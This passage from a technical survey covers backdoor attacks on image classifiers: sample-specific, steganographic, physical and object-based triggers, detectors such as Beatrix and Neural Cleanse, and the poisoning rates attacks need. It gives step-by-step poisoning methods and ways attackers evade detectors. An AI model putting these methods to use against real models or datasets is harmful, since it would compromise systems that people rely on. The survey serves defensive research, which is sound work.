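2. Generate a trigger for each image and paste it at one of the allowed positions.
3. Measure how far the classifier's answers on these images are from the target label.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce both losses, and the generator to reduce the loss on triggered images.

This procedure does not reward variety, and on handwritten digits the generator's triggers looked almost identical until Salem and colleagues added a layer that randomly switches off some of its outputs. Another version, c-BaN, also takes the target label as an input, so that the pattern determines the label and any label can use any position. It worked with 8 or 16 positions as well as with 4, but both the success rate and clean accuracy dropped sharply when the square could appear anywhere.

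On digits, c-BaN needed triggers on 30% of the training data to reach a 100% success rate. About 10% was enough when the attacker trained the generator beforehand and then only poisoned the data. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 produced triggers that worked on digits, so it didn't need to be trained on similar images.

The detector Neural Cleanse found none of these backdoors, but the tested models had a backdoor for every label, and it can miss fixed triggers in that case too. MNTD trains a detector to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Of 50 separately trained MNTD detectors, 49 flagged the Random Backdoor model, 49 flagged c-BaN and 37 flagged BaN. Salem and colleagues then trained a c-BaN model to lower MNTD's score, and only one of the 50 detectors flagged it.

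These triggers depend on random numbers, not the image, so a square that works on one picture works on any other. For this reason, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) do not count them as sample-specific in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*. Still, an attacker whose trigger gets blocked can generate a new one for the same picture.

### Matching the trigger to its image

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, made the trigger depend on the image. Their generator takes a picture and produces a pattern and a mask, which combine with the picture in the same way as in Neural Cleanse. The attacker first trains the part that makes the mask, and then trains the part that makes the pattern together with the classifier. For each training image, the program chooses at random between three treatments:

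- With probability 10%, it adds the image's own trigger and trains the classifier to give the target label.
- With probability 10%, it adds a trigger made for a different image and trains the classifier to give the correct label. Nguyen and Tran call this the *cross-trigger* mode.
- Otherwise, it leaves the image and label alone.

A *diversity loss* keeps the generator from producing the same trigger every time. For two images x and x′ with patterns g(x) and g(x′), it is

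‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

where ‖·‖ measures the size of a difference. If two images are 10 units apart and their patterns only 2 units apart, the loss is 5. Moving the patterns 20 units apart reduces it to 0.5. The program adds this loss to the ordinary classification loss and minimises the sum.

After training, Nguyen and Tran tested the networks on clean images, on images with their own triggers, and on images with another image's trigger:

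| Dataset | Clean images, accuracy (%) | Own trigger, ASR (%) | Another image's trigger, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| German road signs | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

A trigger made for one image mostly fails on others. On CIFAR-10, adding a trigger made for a different image lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, but the network still classifies most images correctly.

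Nguyen and Tran removed parts of the training in turn to see which mattered. Without the cross-trigger mode, the attack worked just as well on matching images, but accuracy with mismatched triggers fell to about 10%, which is what a network would score on ten equal classes if it gave nearly every image the target label. Neural Cleanse then detected the backdoor easily, with an anomaly index of 9.43 against a threshold of 2. Hiding the backdoor therefore required training the network to reject triggers on the wrong images, as well as making the triggers different.

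Without the diversity loss, the generator produced one pattern for all images. The classifier then had to give the same triggered image both the target label and the correct label, and failed to learn either task. With neither the diversity loss nor the cross-trigger mode, the attack became an ordinary BadNets attack.

The full attack passed Neural Cleanse. It also passed STRIP, because blending changes the picture and the trigger no longer matches it. After heavy smoothing of the test images, the attack success rate was still 99.67%, while accuracy on clean images fell to 35.24%. This may not show that the trigger is robust, because Nguyen and Tran do not report which wrong labels the smoothed clean images received. If most of them received the target label, smoothing alone could account for part of the success rate. An all-to-all version of the attack has no single target label, so smoothing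 could not inflate its success rate in this way, and there the same smoothing cut the success rate from 93.16% to 35.29%.

This attack requires full control of training, which took about 600 epochs. Its triggers are also visible. Nguyen and Tran call the patterns unnatural and say later work could make them less noticeable.

### LIRA: training a faint trigger with the classifier

LIRA, a 2021 attack by Khoa Doan and others, also trains a generator and a classifier together, but it limits how much the generator can change each pixel. The triggered image is

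T(x) = x + g(x), with no pixel of g(x) larger than ε,

where g(x) is noise that the generator computes for the image x, and ε is the limit. The classifier minimises a weighted sum of its loss on clean images and its loss on triggered images. The generator looks for the noise, within the limit, that best pushes the current classifier towards the target label.

The attack by Liao, Zhong and colleagues also computed a faint pattern, but against a fixed substitute network. LIRA trains the generator and the classifier together. The generator finds small changes that the classifier already responds to, and the classifier then learns to respond to them more strongly. This should allow a fainter trigger than computing the noise once and relying on the victim's training to implant it, but it requires the attacker to control training.

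*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) uses the same kind of joint training but also gives the generator the target label c, so that T(c, x) = x + g(c, x). The attacker can then choose any target label for any image after training.

The joint objective does not prevent one image's noise from triggering the backdoor on another image. Nguyen and Tran's experiment without the cross-trigger mode suggests that a classifier may well respond to mismatched triggers if training never penalises them.

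### ISSBA: a hidden string in every image

Generators that learn alongside the classifier are no use to an attacker who can only supply data. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, solved this with *steganography*, the practice of hiding a message inside something else. Their attack, usually called ISSBA, works as follows:

1. Train two networks together on clean images. The *encoder* takes an image and a short string and returns an image that looks almost the same. The *decoder* tries to read the string back from the encoded image.
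2. Choose one string, such as the name of the target label.
3. Run some of the training images through the encoder with this string and give them the target label.
4. Send the data to the victim, who trains a classifier in the ordinary way.
5. At test time, run any image through the encoder with the same string.

The trigger is the difference between the encoded image and the original. The encoder hides the same string each time but fits the noise to each image, so the trigger varies. The older attack that writes text into an image's lowest bits puts the same bits in the same places every time.

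Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on 200 classes from ImageNet, with 100,000 training images, and on photographs of 100 celebrities from a dataset called MS-Celeb-1M. They poisoned 10% of the training images:

| Attack | ImageNet, BA (%) | ImageNet, ASR (%) | Faces, BA (%) | Faces, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | – | 97.3 | – |
| BadNets | 85.9 | 99.7 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Blend | 85.1 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 99.1 |
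| ISSBA | 85.5 | 99.5 | 96.5 | 100 |

ISSBA worked about as well as BadNets, and its success rate was still above 95% with 2% of the images poisoned. Training the encoder for ImageNet took seven and a half hours, but an attacker can reuse it. An encoder trained only on faces gave a success rate of 99.4% on ImageNet.

The noise is stronger than "invisible" suggests. The reported similarity scores for ImageNet imply a root-mean-square change of about 11 brightness levels per pixel, and the largest pixel change in each image averaged 83 levels. Blend, which here mixed in only a small square at 10% strength, scored far better on both measures. Li and colleagues say the blended square is still obvious on dark backgrounds, while their images look natural.

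ISSBA also withstood several defences better than BadNets and Blend. Neural Cleanse recovered something like the white square from the other two attacks, but only a meaningless pattern from ISSBA. STRIP was less able to separate ISSBA's triggered images from clean ones. *Fine-pruning* removes units that stay inactive on clean images. When it removed 20% of the units in the last convolutional layer, the success rates of BadNets and Blend fell sharply, but ISSBA's stayed above 95%. Li and colleagues suggest that a simple fixed pattern needs only a few separate units, while a trigger that varies with the image involves more of the network.

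Their test of Spectral Signatures is less convincing because the method assumes that poisoned images are a minority, and here they were not. The test used 50 clean and 50 poisoned images, and some clean ones received unexpectedly high outlier scores. The ImageNet attack put about 10,000 poisoned images under the target label, "goldfish", where they outnumbered the genuine ones by about twenty to one, and anyone who looked would notice the wrong labels.

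### Do the triggers work on other images?

ISSBA's training has no cross-trigger mode, so Li and colleagues checked whether each trigger worked only on its own image. They took the noise computed for one test image and added it to another. On ImageNet, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%. On faces, it only fell from 100% to 98.1%, so a defender with one triggered face could copy its trigger onto others, much as with BadNets. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise transfers because the faces are so similar.

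Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) criticise ISSBA for this in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*. In their own data-only attack, the attacker marks an image visibly, for example by colouring its edges dark red, and then runs it through a network trained to remove such marks. The result looks close to the original but keeps traces of the process. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 94% to 95% of triggered ImageNet pictures and more than 99% of faces. When Zhang and colleagues moved the traces from one image to another, the success rate was at most 1.52%.

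The backdoor may respond to any picture that has passed through the mark-removing network, rather than to the coloured edges. Zhang and colleagues also tried marking corners and blending in noise, and the finished images differed from the originals by similar amounts in all three cases. They could have checked this by running unmarked pictures through the network, but report no such test.

### What the triggers still have in common

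The poisoned images in an attack of this kind must still share some feature. If they shared nothing, the classifier could only memorise them one by one, and the backdoor would fail on new images. ISSBA succeeds on nearly all test images, and it succeeded on 99.9% to 100% of images that Li and colleagues had filled with random pixels before encoding, so the classifier must respond to something that the encoder adds to any picture. On ImageNet, a defender can't simply cut that feature out and paste it elsewhere, but the feature may still leave traces inside the network.

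Ma and colleagues looked for such traces with a detector called Beatrix, which doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger. Like Activation Clustering, it relies on triggered images keeping features of their original class, but it looks for combinations of features that are unusual for the label the network gives.

Each convolutional layer has many *channels*, and each channel records where one feature appears in the image. Beatrix compares the channels in pairs:

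1. Run a few clean images of each class through the network, typically 30, and record the channels of one layer.
2. For each pair of channels, multiply their values position by position and add up the products. The table of these sums is called a *Gram matrix*.
3. Repeat this with the values raised to higher powers, usually up to the fourth, which gives more weight to strong responses. Take the matching root of each sum.
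4. For each number in these tables, find the median over the clean images of a class and the typical distance from it (the median absolute deviation). Treat anything within ten such distances of the median as normal.
5. For a new image, measure how far its numbers fall outside the normal range for its predicted class, and average the result.
6. Flag the image if the average exceeds a threshold, such as one that 95% of clean images stay below.

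Suppose two channels each have the value 2 at one position and 0 at another. If the 2s are at the same position, the sum of the products is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. If they are at different positions, the sum is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. Each channel has the same average in both cases, so a detector that used only averages would not distinguish them.

The same holds for groups of images. If a group's feature vectors v have average u and covariance matrix S, the average of vvᵀ is uuᵀ + S. Two groups with the same u can still differ in S, which describes how their features vary together. Spectral Signatures, by contrast, depends on a large distance between the averages of clean and poisoned images.

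To find target labels, Beatrix also splits the images under each label into flagged and unflagged groups and measures how much the groups' features differ. It reports labels with an unusually large difference.

Ma and colleagues compared detectors by *F1 score*, which combines the share of true cases that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100%.

| Detector | What it looks for | Fixed patches, CIFAR-10 (%) | Input-aware attack, CIFAR-10 (%) | ISSBA, ImageNet (%) |
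|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Target labels | 66.7 | 30.8 | 21.9 |
| Activation Clustering | Target labels | 79.1 | 42.1 | 50.7 |
| Beatrix | Target labels | 92.7 | 90.9 | 91.9 |
| STRIP | Triggered images | 91.7 | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Beatrix | Triggered images | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.7 |

The older detectors did much worse on sample-specific triggers than on fixed patches, as the attackers had claimed, while Beatrix did about equally well on both. Activation Clustering still flagged 90% of ISSBA's true target labels, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false.

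Half of the test images carried a trigger, as in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, so the detection scores understate how large a share of alarms would be false if triggers were rarer. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix's scores imply that it flagged about 5% of clean images. If only one image in a thousand carried a trigger, about 48 of every 49 alarms would be false. Beatrix also needs access to the network's internal features, so it can't check a model that only returns labels.

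Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about Beatrix and controls training. This attacker adds a term to the loss that pulls the Gram matrices of triggered images towards those of clean images from the target class. On CIFAR-10, with a strong version of this term, Beatrix caught only 14.0% of triggered images at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images. But accuracy on clean images fell to 69.5%, which any user would notice.

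A term half as strong may be the more serious threat. With it, Beatrix caught only 51.7% of triggered images at the same threshold, and the attack success rate was still 94.6%. Benign accuracy was 89.8%, about four points below that of the ordinary input-aware attack, but a user who didn't know what accuracy to expect might accept such a model. The same setting worked much less well on road signs, where Beatrix still caught 93.6% of triggered images.

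### Models taken from phone apps

Most of these tests used networks the researchers had trained themselves. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, tried the approach on models that developers had released. They collected 38,387 Android apps and extracted 89 models. Eleven of these were image classifiers whose purpose and labels they could fully work out, including ones for recognising banknotes, retinal diseases and rotten fruit.

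An app usually stores its model in a form that can run but can't be trained. Wei and colleagues rebuilt each model as a trainable network with the same weights, then gathered images for its labels, since they didn't have the original training data. They used the same type of encoder as ISSBA to hide a string in some of the images, changed those images' labels, retrained the network and converted it back to the app's format.

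| Attack | Average BA (%) | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.22 | – |
| BadNets | 90.83 | 95.34 |
| Faint random noise | 90.98 | 95.64 |
| Encoded string | 91.15 | 96.38 |

The encoded string succeeded on 86.39% to 100% of triggered images, depending on the model. On average, it beat a plain white square by only about one percentage point, so any larger advantage of a sample-specific trigger would have to come from being harder to see or detect. The encoded images were closer to the originals than those of the other attacks, but Wei and colleagues did not run backdoor detectors on the models.

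The experiment shows that the method works on networks built for real products, but it was not an attack on apps in use. An attacker would still have to replace the model inside an app, get people to install the altered version, and run each test image through the encoder before the app's model processes it.

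## Can a trigger work through a camera?

Nearly all the attacks so far, like the one on phone apps, need somebody to edit the image file before the model processes it. A person in front of a security camera can't edit the image, but can wear a hat that serves as the trigger. Objects used this way are called *physical triggers*. An early example was the Post-it note on the stop sign in the BadNets experiments.

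A trigger worn in front of a camera looks different from one photograph to the next. It appears smaller when the wearer steps back, narrower when they turn their head, and different in colour when the light changes. Its position in the image also varies. A BadNets patch is pasted into every poisoned image with the same size, colour and position, so nothing in training makes the network respond to other versions of it.

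### Moving the patch

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) measured how changes in a trigger's position and brightness affect the attack. They put a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey square in the bottom-right corner of CIFAR-10 images and poisoned a quarter of the training set. With the square in its usual place, the attack success rate was 100%. When they moved it by two or three pixels in the test images, the rate fell below 50%. They then left the square in place and changed the brightness of its grey pixels. Darkening them made the success rate drop sharply, but brightening them had no effect.

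These networks may be more sensitive to position than most. Training programs often shift each image by a few pixels at random to add variety. Li and colleagues did this before they added the square, so the square never moved. If an attacker only supplies data, the victim's program shifts the square with the rest of the image, which should make the backdoor somewhat less dependent on one position.

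A defender can exploit this weakness without knowing what the trigger looks like. Li and colleagues tried flipping test images from left to right. They also tried ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position in a black frame of the original size. The table gives success rates for one of their two networks. "Blend" means a small square mixed in at 20% strength, and the last row is the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues.

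| Attack | No defence (%) | Flip (%) | Shrink by 4 pixels (%) | Shrink by 4 pixels, trigger moved in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Blend | 100 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 99.5 |
| Label-consistent | 98.7 | 98.8 | 4.8 | 98.7 |

Flipping had no effect on the label-consistent attack because its trigger is symmetrical. Shrinking worked against all three attacks, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.1% to 91.4% for the BadNets network and from 91.9% to 87.6% for the other network. Neither change takes noticeable time, whereas Neural Cleanse took about 22 hours.

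Changing the colours of the test images, or adding noise, hardly weakened the attack. Even when noise had cut accuracy on clean images to 36.4%, the BadNets trigger still worked every time. The defence tests used a white square instead of a grey one, and a stronger trigger can probably lose more of its contrast before it fails. This may explain the apparent conflict with the result for the darkened square.

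The last column shows the results when the attacker counters this by flipping and shrinking the poisoned images at random during training. The network then learns the trigger at many positions and several sizes. If the defender shrinks the test images by more than the attacker did in training, the success rate falls steeply again. Li and colleagues applied a new random change each time the program used a poisoned image, which requires control of the training. An attacker who can only supply data could instead provide images in which the trigger has already been moved.

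Li and colleagues also printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The network trained with moving triggers gave every photograph the target label, while the ordinary BadNets network gave it to none. But they used too few pictures to estimate how often either attack would work.

### Glasses

A trigger that people can wear is more useful against face recognition than a printed square. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested glasses as a trigger in the 2017 paper that introduced Blend. They took pictures of black-framed reading glasses and purple sunglasses from the internet and pasted them onto images of faces, replacing only the pixels under the glasses. With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned images among about 600,000 were enough for a success rate of about 90%. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, about the same as without the attack. Pasting on a different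 pair of glasses never produced the target label.

They then made the glasses faint in the training images, at 20% strength, and used them at full strength in the test images. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images still gave a success rate above 90%. With the large black-framed glasses, the same number gave 7.25%, and the attack needed about ten times as many images to match the sunglasses. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they change a larger area around the eyes.

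For the physical test, they photographed five friends from five angles, first in real black sunglasses and then in red-framed reading glasses. To test one person, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 face images with faint glasses pasted on, so the network had never seen the test person's face. They found that the attacker has to include real photographs among the poisoned samples as well as edited ones.

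Success depended heavily on who wore the glasses. Each person was photographed five times in each pair. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, the attack worked on every photograph of two of the five people, but even with 200 it failed on some photographs of the other three. The reading glasses were harder to implant, though with 80 poisoned images they worked on at least one photograph of each person. Results also varied by network. For one person in reading glasses, 200 poisoned images were not enough for complete success on the first network, but 20 were enough on another. With so few photographs, some of this variation may be chance.

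The attack worked better, and needed fewer poisoned images, when the glasses pasted into the training images were at full strength. Making the glasses fainter to get past an inspector therefore makes the attack somewhat less reliable in front of the camera.

### Ten volunteers and seven objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a much larger test. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, 2,670 with a trigger and 535 without. The triggers were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The attacker controlled only the data. The victim took a network already trained on faces and retrained its last layers on the volunteers' photographs, a quarter of which were poisoned.

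The table gives the attack success rate for three types of network, averaged over ten target labels, and the lowest benign accuracy among the three. Without a backdoor, the networks recognised 99% to 100% of clean photographs.

| Object | VGG16 (%) | ResNet50 (%) | DenseNet (%) | Lowest benign accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
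| Tattoo, outline | 99 | 99 | 95 | 90 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 | 99 | 95 | 90 |
| White tape | 98 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bandana | 98 | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| Earrings | 69 | 58 | 85 | 63 |

Six of the seven objects worked well on almost every network. The sunglasses barely affected clean accuracy, but the stickers and tattoos lowered it by up to ten points, which is more than the negligible effect Wenger and colleagues describe. The success rates may be slightly inflated because the measure probably includes photographs of the target person. Networks without a backdoor scored about 10% on it.

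Blur, compression and noise also did little to stop the sunglasses and bandana triggers, even when these distortions noticeably lowered accuracy on clean photographs. In frames taken from new phone videos, the bandana worked 95% of the time.

The earrings failed because of their position rather than their size, since tattoos about as small had worked. Wenger and colleagues highlighted the parts of the images that most affected the network's answer, and found that it relied on the middle of the face and little on the edges. They then edited the photographs to move the triggers and trained new VGG16 networks. Moving the earrings to the middle of the face raised their success rate from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses to the neck lowered their rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana lowered its rate from 98% to 72%.

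The network had learned its features from ordinary faces, and retraining only its last layers probably could not make it much more responsive to the ears. This also explains why the earrings lowered clean accuracy, as very faint Blend patterns had done. The network learned the wrong labels from the faces instead of the earrings, and then gave the target label to clean photographs of the same people. On DenseNet, sunglasses and a bandana at the neck still had success rates of 100% and 95%, but clean accuracy fell to 82% and 64%. The network may therefore have been responding more to the faces than to the objects.

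Wenger and colleagues also poisoned the training data by pasting the sunglasses or the bandana onto photographs. Real objects then set off the backdoor about as often as pasted ones did. This conflicts with the finding by Chen, Liu and colleagues that an attacker needs some real photographs, most likely because Wenger and colleagues had an easier task. Their test photographs showed people whose faces were also in the training set, the glasses were at full strength, and they poisoned up to 40% of the data.

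The attack can work even when the attacker controls only part of the dataset. In another test, the attacker supplied the photographs of the ten volunteers, and the target was one of the 65 public figures who made up the rest of the dataset. Sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but the success rate fell to 85% for dot stickers and 68% for white tape.

Four defences did poorly against the six objects that worked. Neural Cleanse detected 60% of the networks with a dot-sticker backdoor, but only 10% of those with sunglasses and none with a bandana or tattoo. STRIP, which blends other pictures over each photograph, caught 11% to 41% of the triggered ones. An object is less distinct than a bright square after blending, so the prediction changes as it would for a clean image. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures each found roughly half of the poisoned photographs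 or fewer, and Activation Clustering also flagged most of the clean ones.

Wenger and colleagues explain the last two failures by showing that triggered and clean photographs activate many of the same units. That may be part of the reason, but both detectors also assume that poisoned images are a minority under the target label. At a poisoning rate of 25%, about 143 poisoned photographs were labeled with the target's name, while the average volunteer had only about 43 clean ones. The detectors might also have failed on a digital patch at that rate.

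### Features that are already in the picture

An attacker can use a feature that some ordinary pictures already contain, called a *semantic* trigger, instead of adding an object. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found three such features among the cars in CIFAR-10: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21 images) and a wall with vertical stripes in the background (12 images). The attacker gives these cars a wrong label without changing the pixels. At test time, any green car, for example, can then act as the trigger without changes to the image or the scene.

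The setting is *federated learning*, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. The attacker is one of the participants and controls the training of one copy, which an attacker who can only poison data cannot do.

A rare feature appears in few images, which limits both training and testing. *PRECAD* (2021), a paper on defending federated learning, used the striped walls as the trigger and labelled the cars "bird". The test set had only four such cars, so the experimenters measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. A high score would be weak evidence that the backdoor works on other cars in front of other walls.

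Larger datasets offer more choice. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear together:

1. Draw a graph with a point for each kind of object and a line between two objects that share at least one photograph. Give the line a weight equal to the number of shared photographs.
2. Look for an object with strong links to many others. This is the trigger.
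3. Among its neighbours, choose classes that seldom appear with each other, so that the network doesn't mistake one of them for the trigger.
4. Give the target label to the photographs that show one of these classes together with the trigger. Keep photographs of the same classes without the trigger as clean examples.

In Open Images, for example, jeans could serve as a trigger for skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. The attacker changes nothing but labels.

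In a *composite* attack, the trigger is a combination of familiar things. Ma and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10 in which images that mix an airplane with a car are labeled "bird". A defender who searches for an unfamiliar pattern finds none, because airplanes and cars are both normal content with their own labels. The combination was still detectable in the network's features, and their detector, Beatrix, flagged only the "bird" label.

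### Objects added by an image editor

Photographing people in sunglasses takes work, and existing datasets limit the choice of trigger. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, used generative models to avoid both problems. Their attack, VSSC, is data-only:

1. Ask a language model for common objects that would look natural with the classes in the dataset.
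2. Try each object on some sample images, and keep it if enough of the edited images pass the check in step 4.
3. Choose one object, such as a red flower, and have an image-editing model add it to the images to be poisoned. The model decides where the flower goes and how it looks.
4. Ask a model that can read images whether the object is there and fits the background. If not, edit the image again.
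5. Give the images that pass the target label.

The flower's shape, size and position vary between pictures, so the network has to learn something closer to "red flower" than to a fixed set of pixels. This variation has much the same effect as moving the patch during training.

Wang and colleagues used photographs of 15 dog breeds and of 11 kinds of food, and poisoned 5% of each training set. On edited test images, the success rate on one network was 90% to 96%, slightly below the 99.6% of BadNets. They then printed the test images and photographed the prints:

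| Attack | Dogs, printed (%) | Food, printed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0 | 6.67 |
| Blend | 26.19 | 33.33 |
| VSSC | 97.62 | 93.33 |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/42 for dogs and 1/30 for food, so the tests probably used only 42 and 30 photographs. The gap is too large to be chance, but the comparison favors VSSC because it left out a BadNets attack with moving patches, which had still worked after the images were printed and photographed in the test by Li and colleagues.

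Wang and colleagues also took 100 photographs of scenes with each real object. At a poisoning rate of 5%, attacks using real flowers, dog harnesses, nuts and strawberries succeeded 59% to 68% of the time on two networks. At 30%, they succeeded 81% to 100% of the time. The editing model's flowers evidently differ from real ones in ways that affect the network's predictions, and the attacker needs many more poisoned images to make up for this.

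Newer attacks apply the same idea to other tasks. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) edits a chosen region of a road photograph and penalises changes to the lanes and surroundings. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) attacks federated learning by adding realistic black sunglasses to images of people. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a real mug as the trigger against object detectors. The attacker photographs the mug from several sides and pastes it into training images at many positions and sizes. This extends the method of Li and colleagues from a flat patch to a solid object.

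### Setting off the backdoor by accident

An everyday object used as a trigger, such as a red flower, can appear in an ordinary photograph and set off the backdoor by accident, which is unlikely with BadNets' white square in a fixed corner. Wenger and colleagues measured how often similar objects set off their backdoors by photographing the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. When the trigger was the bandana, more than half of these accessories produced the target label over 50% of the time. When it was the sunglasses, the accessories produced the target label 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did.

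The sunglasses were more specific because three of the volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the network learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target label. When Wenger and colleagues removed those volunteers and retrained the network, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time. The much larger face dataset that Chen, Liu and colleagues used presumably includes people in glasses, which may be why the wrong glasses never set off the backdoor there.

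An attacker can create the same effect on purpose. Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, which made accidental activations much rarer but did not eliminate them. WaNet's noise mode narrows its trigger in a similar way, using slightly different warps instead of other bandanas.

In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) found that, for one pair of volunteers, sunglasses made the network mistake the first person for the second in 26% of photographs before anybody had poisoned the data with sunglasses. They suspect that the second person's eyeglasses looked similar to the sunglasses. They also argue that a physical trigger should work for only one person, such as the attacker, because otherwise innocent people will set it off and report the fault.

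A visible object also makes the wrong labels easier to notice, because the people mislabeled as the target all wear the same sunglasses. A defender without the training data can still test likely objects, since an attacker who wants to look ordinary has few accessories to choose from. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for finding the accessories most likely to trigger a suspect network's backdoor. The true trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

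## How few poisoned samples are enough?

Poisoned images still have wrong labels even when the trigger is hidden, so a poison-label attacker has good reason to alter as few images as possible. An inspector is then less likely to come across one. Small amounts of poison are also harder for automatic detectors to catch. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) set each attack to the lowest poisoning rate that gave a success rate of about 90%. The attacks were then much harder to detect than in the defences' original tests, which used far more poison.

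*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that adds a side branch to the network to absorb what it learns most easily, usually the trigger. Against BadNets and Blend, benign accuracy was lower at a poisoning rate of 1% than at higher rates. According to the paper, this is because a weakly learned trigger is hard to tell apart from the ordinary features that are easiest to learn.

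Most tests aren't designed to find the lowest poisoning rate that works. Abad, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*, list eight earlier papers on patch triggers, four of which tested rates as high as 50%. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (September 2026), the lowest rate tested is still 5%.

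### Rate, number and share of the target class

If an attacker adds 500 triggered images to CIFAR-10 and gives them all the same target label, they make up about 1% of the training set and 9% of the images under that label. On CIFAR-100, they would make up half of the target class. The share of the training set matters most when someone inspects images at random, while the share of the target class matters most when a detector searches one label at a time. The absolute number determines how many images the attacker has to make and slip into the data.

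Papers use "poisoning rate" for more than one quantity. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) use "poison-rate" for the share of the target class that they replace with poisoned images. On their dataset of five kinds of flower, a poison-rate of 10% means 67 to 98 images, or 1.7% to 2.5% of the training set. Papers also differ on what counts as a low rate. In *FRIB*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2022) say a clean-label attack needs only a very low rate, but their figure for handwritten digits is 1.16%, which would be about 700 of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

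### Size, contrast and position

Abad, Xu and colleagues varied both the poisoning rate and the trigger. They put black, white or green squares in five positions on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes). Each square's side was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side, and they poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training data. With four types of network and five repetitions, they report training 10,800 backdoored networks. The victim started from a network already trained on ImageNet and, in most cases, retrained little more than its last layer.

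They conclude that trigger size matters more than the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, enlarging a black corner square from 6% to 8% raised the attack success rate (ASR) on the ResNet-152 network from 40% to more than 90%. On GoogLeNet, the same change in other corners raised it from about 10% to more than 80%. With large squares, the poisoning rate made almost no difference. The comparison is fair because the area of the square and the number of poisoned images both grew fourfold from the lowest setting to the highest.

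Contrast can matter as much as size, though no colour or position was best everywhere. With the smallest square and a poisoning rate of only 0.5%, changing the colour from black to white raised GoogLeNet's ASR from 10% to almost 90%. With ten classes, an ASR of 10% probably means the attack failed completely. On handwritten digits, black squares in the corners seldom worked, because the background is black too. On Tiny ImageNet, corner squares mostly failed whatever the poisoning rate, while squares in the middle worked.

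Results in *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) seem to contradict the finding on size. The paper tested eight attacks on one software platform, with an attacker who retrains a network and then hands it over. Enlarging a faint patch from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised the ASR of most attacks by less than 10 points. Five of the seven attacks that could use a single pixel at full strength reached an ASR above 95% with it. The table gives the paper's results for BadNets and for Trojaning, which computes its patch from the network.

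| Patch | Dataset | BadNets, ASR (%) | Trojaning, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel, full strength | CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| 3 by 3, full strength | CIFAR-10 | 94.5 | 100 |
| 3 by 3, 20% strength | CIFAR-10 | 72.4 | 91.5 |
| 3 by 3, full strength | ImageNet, ten classes | 90.0 | 95.2 |
| 7 by 7, 20% strength | ImageNet, ten classes | 11.4 | 11.6 |

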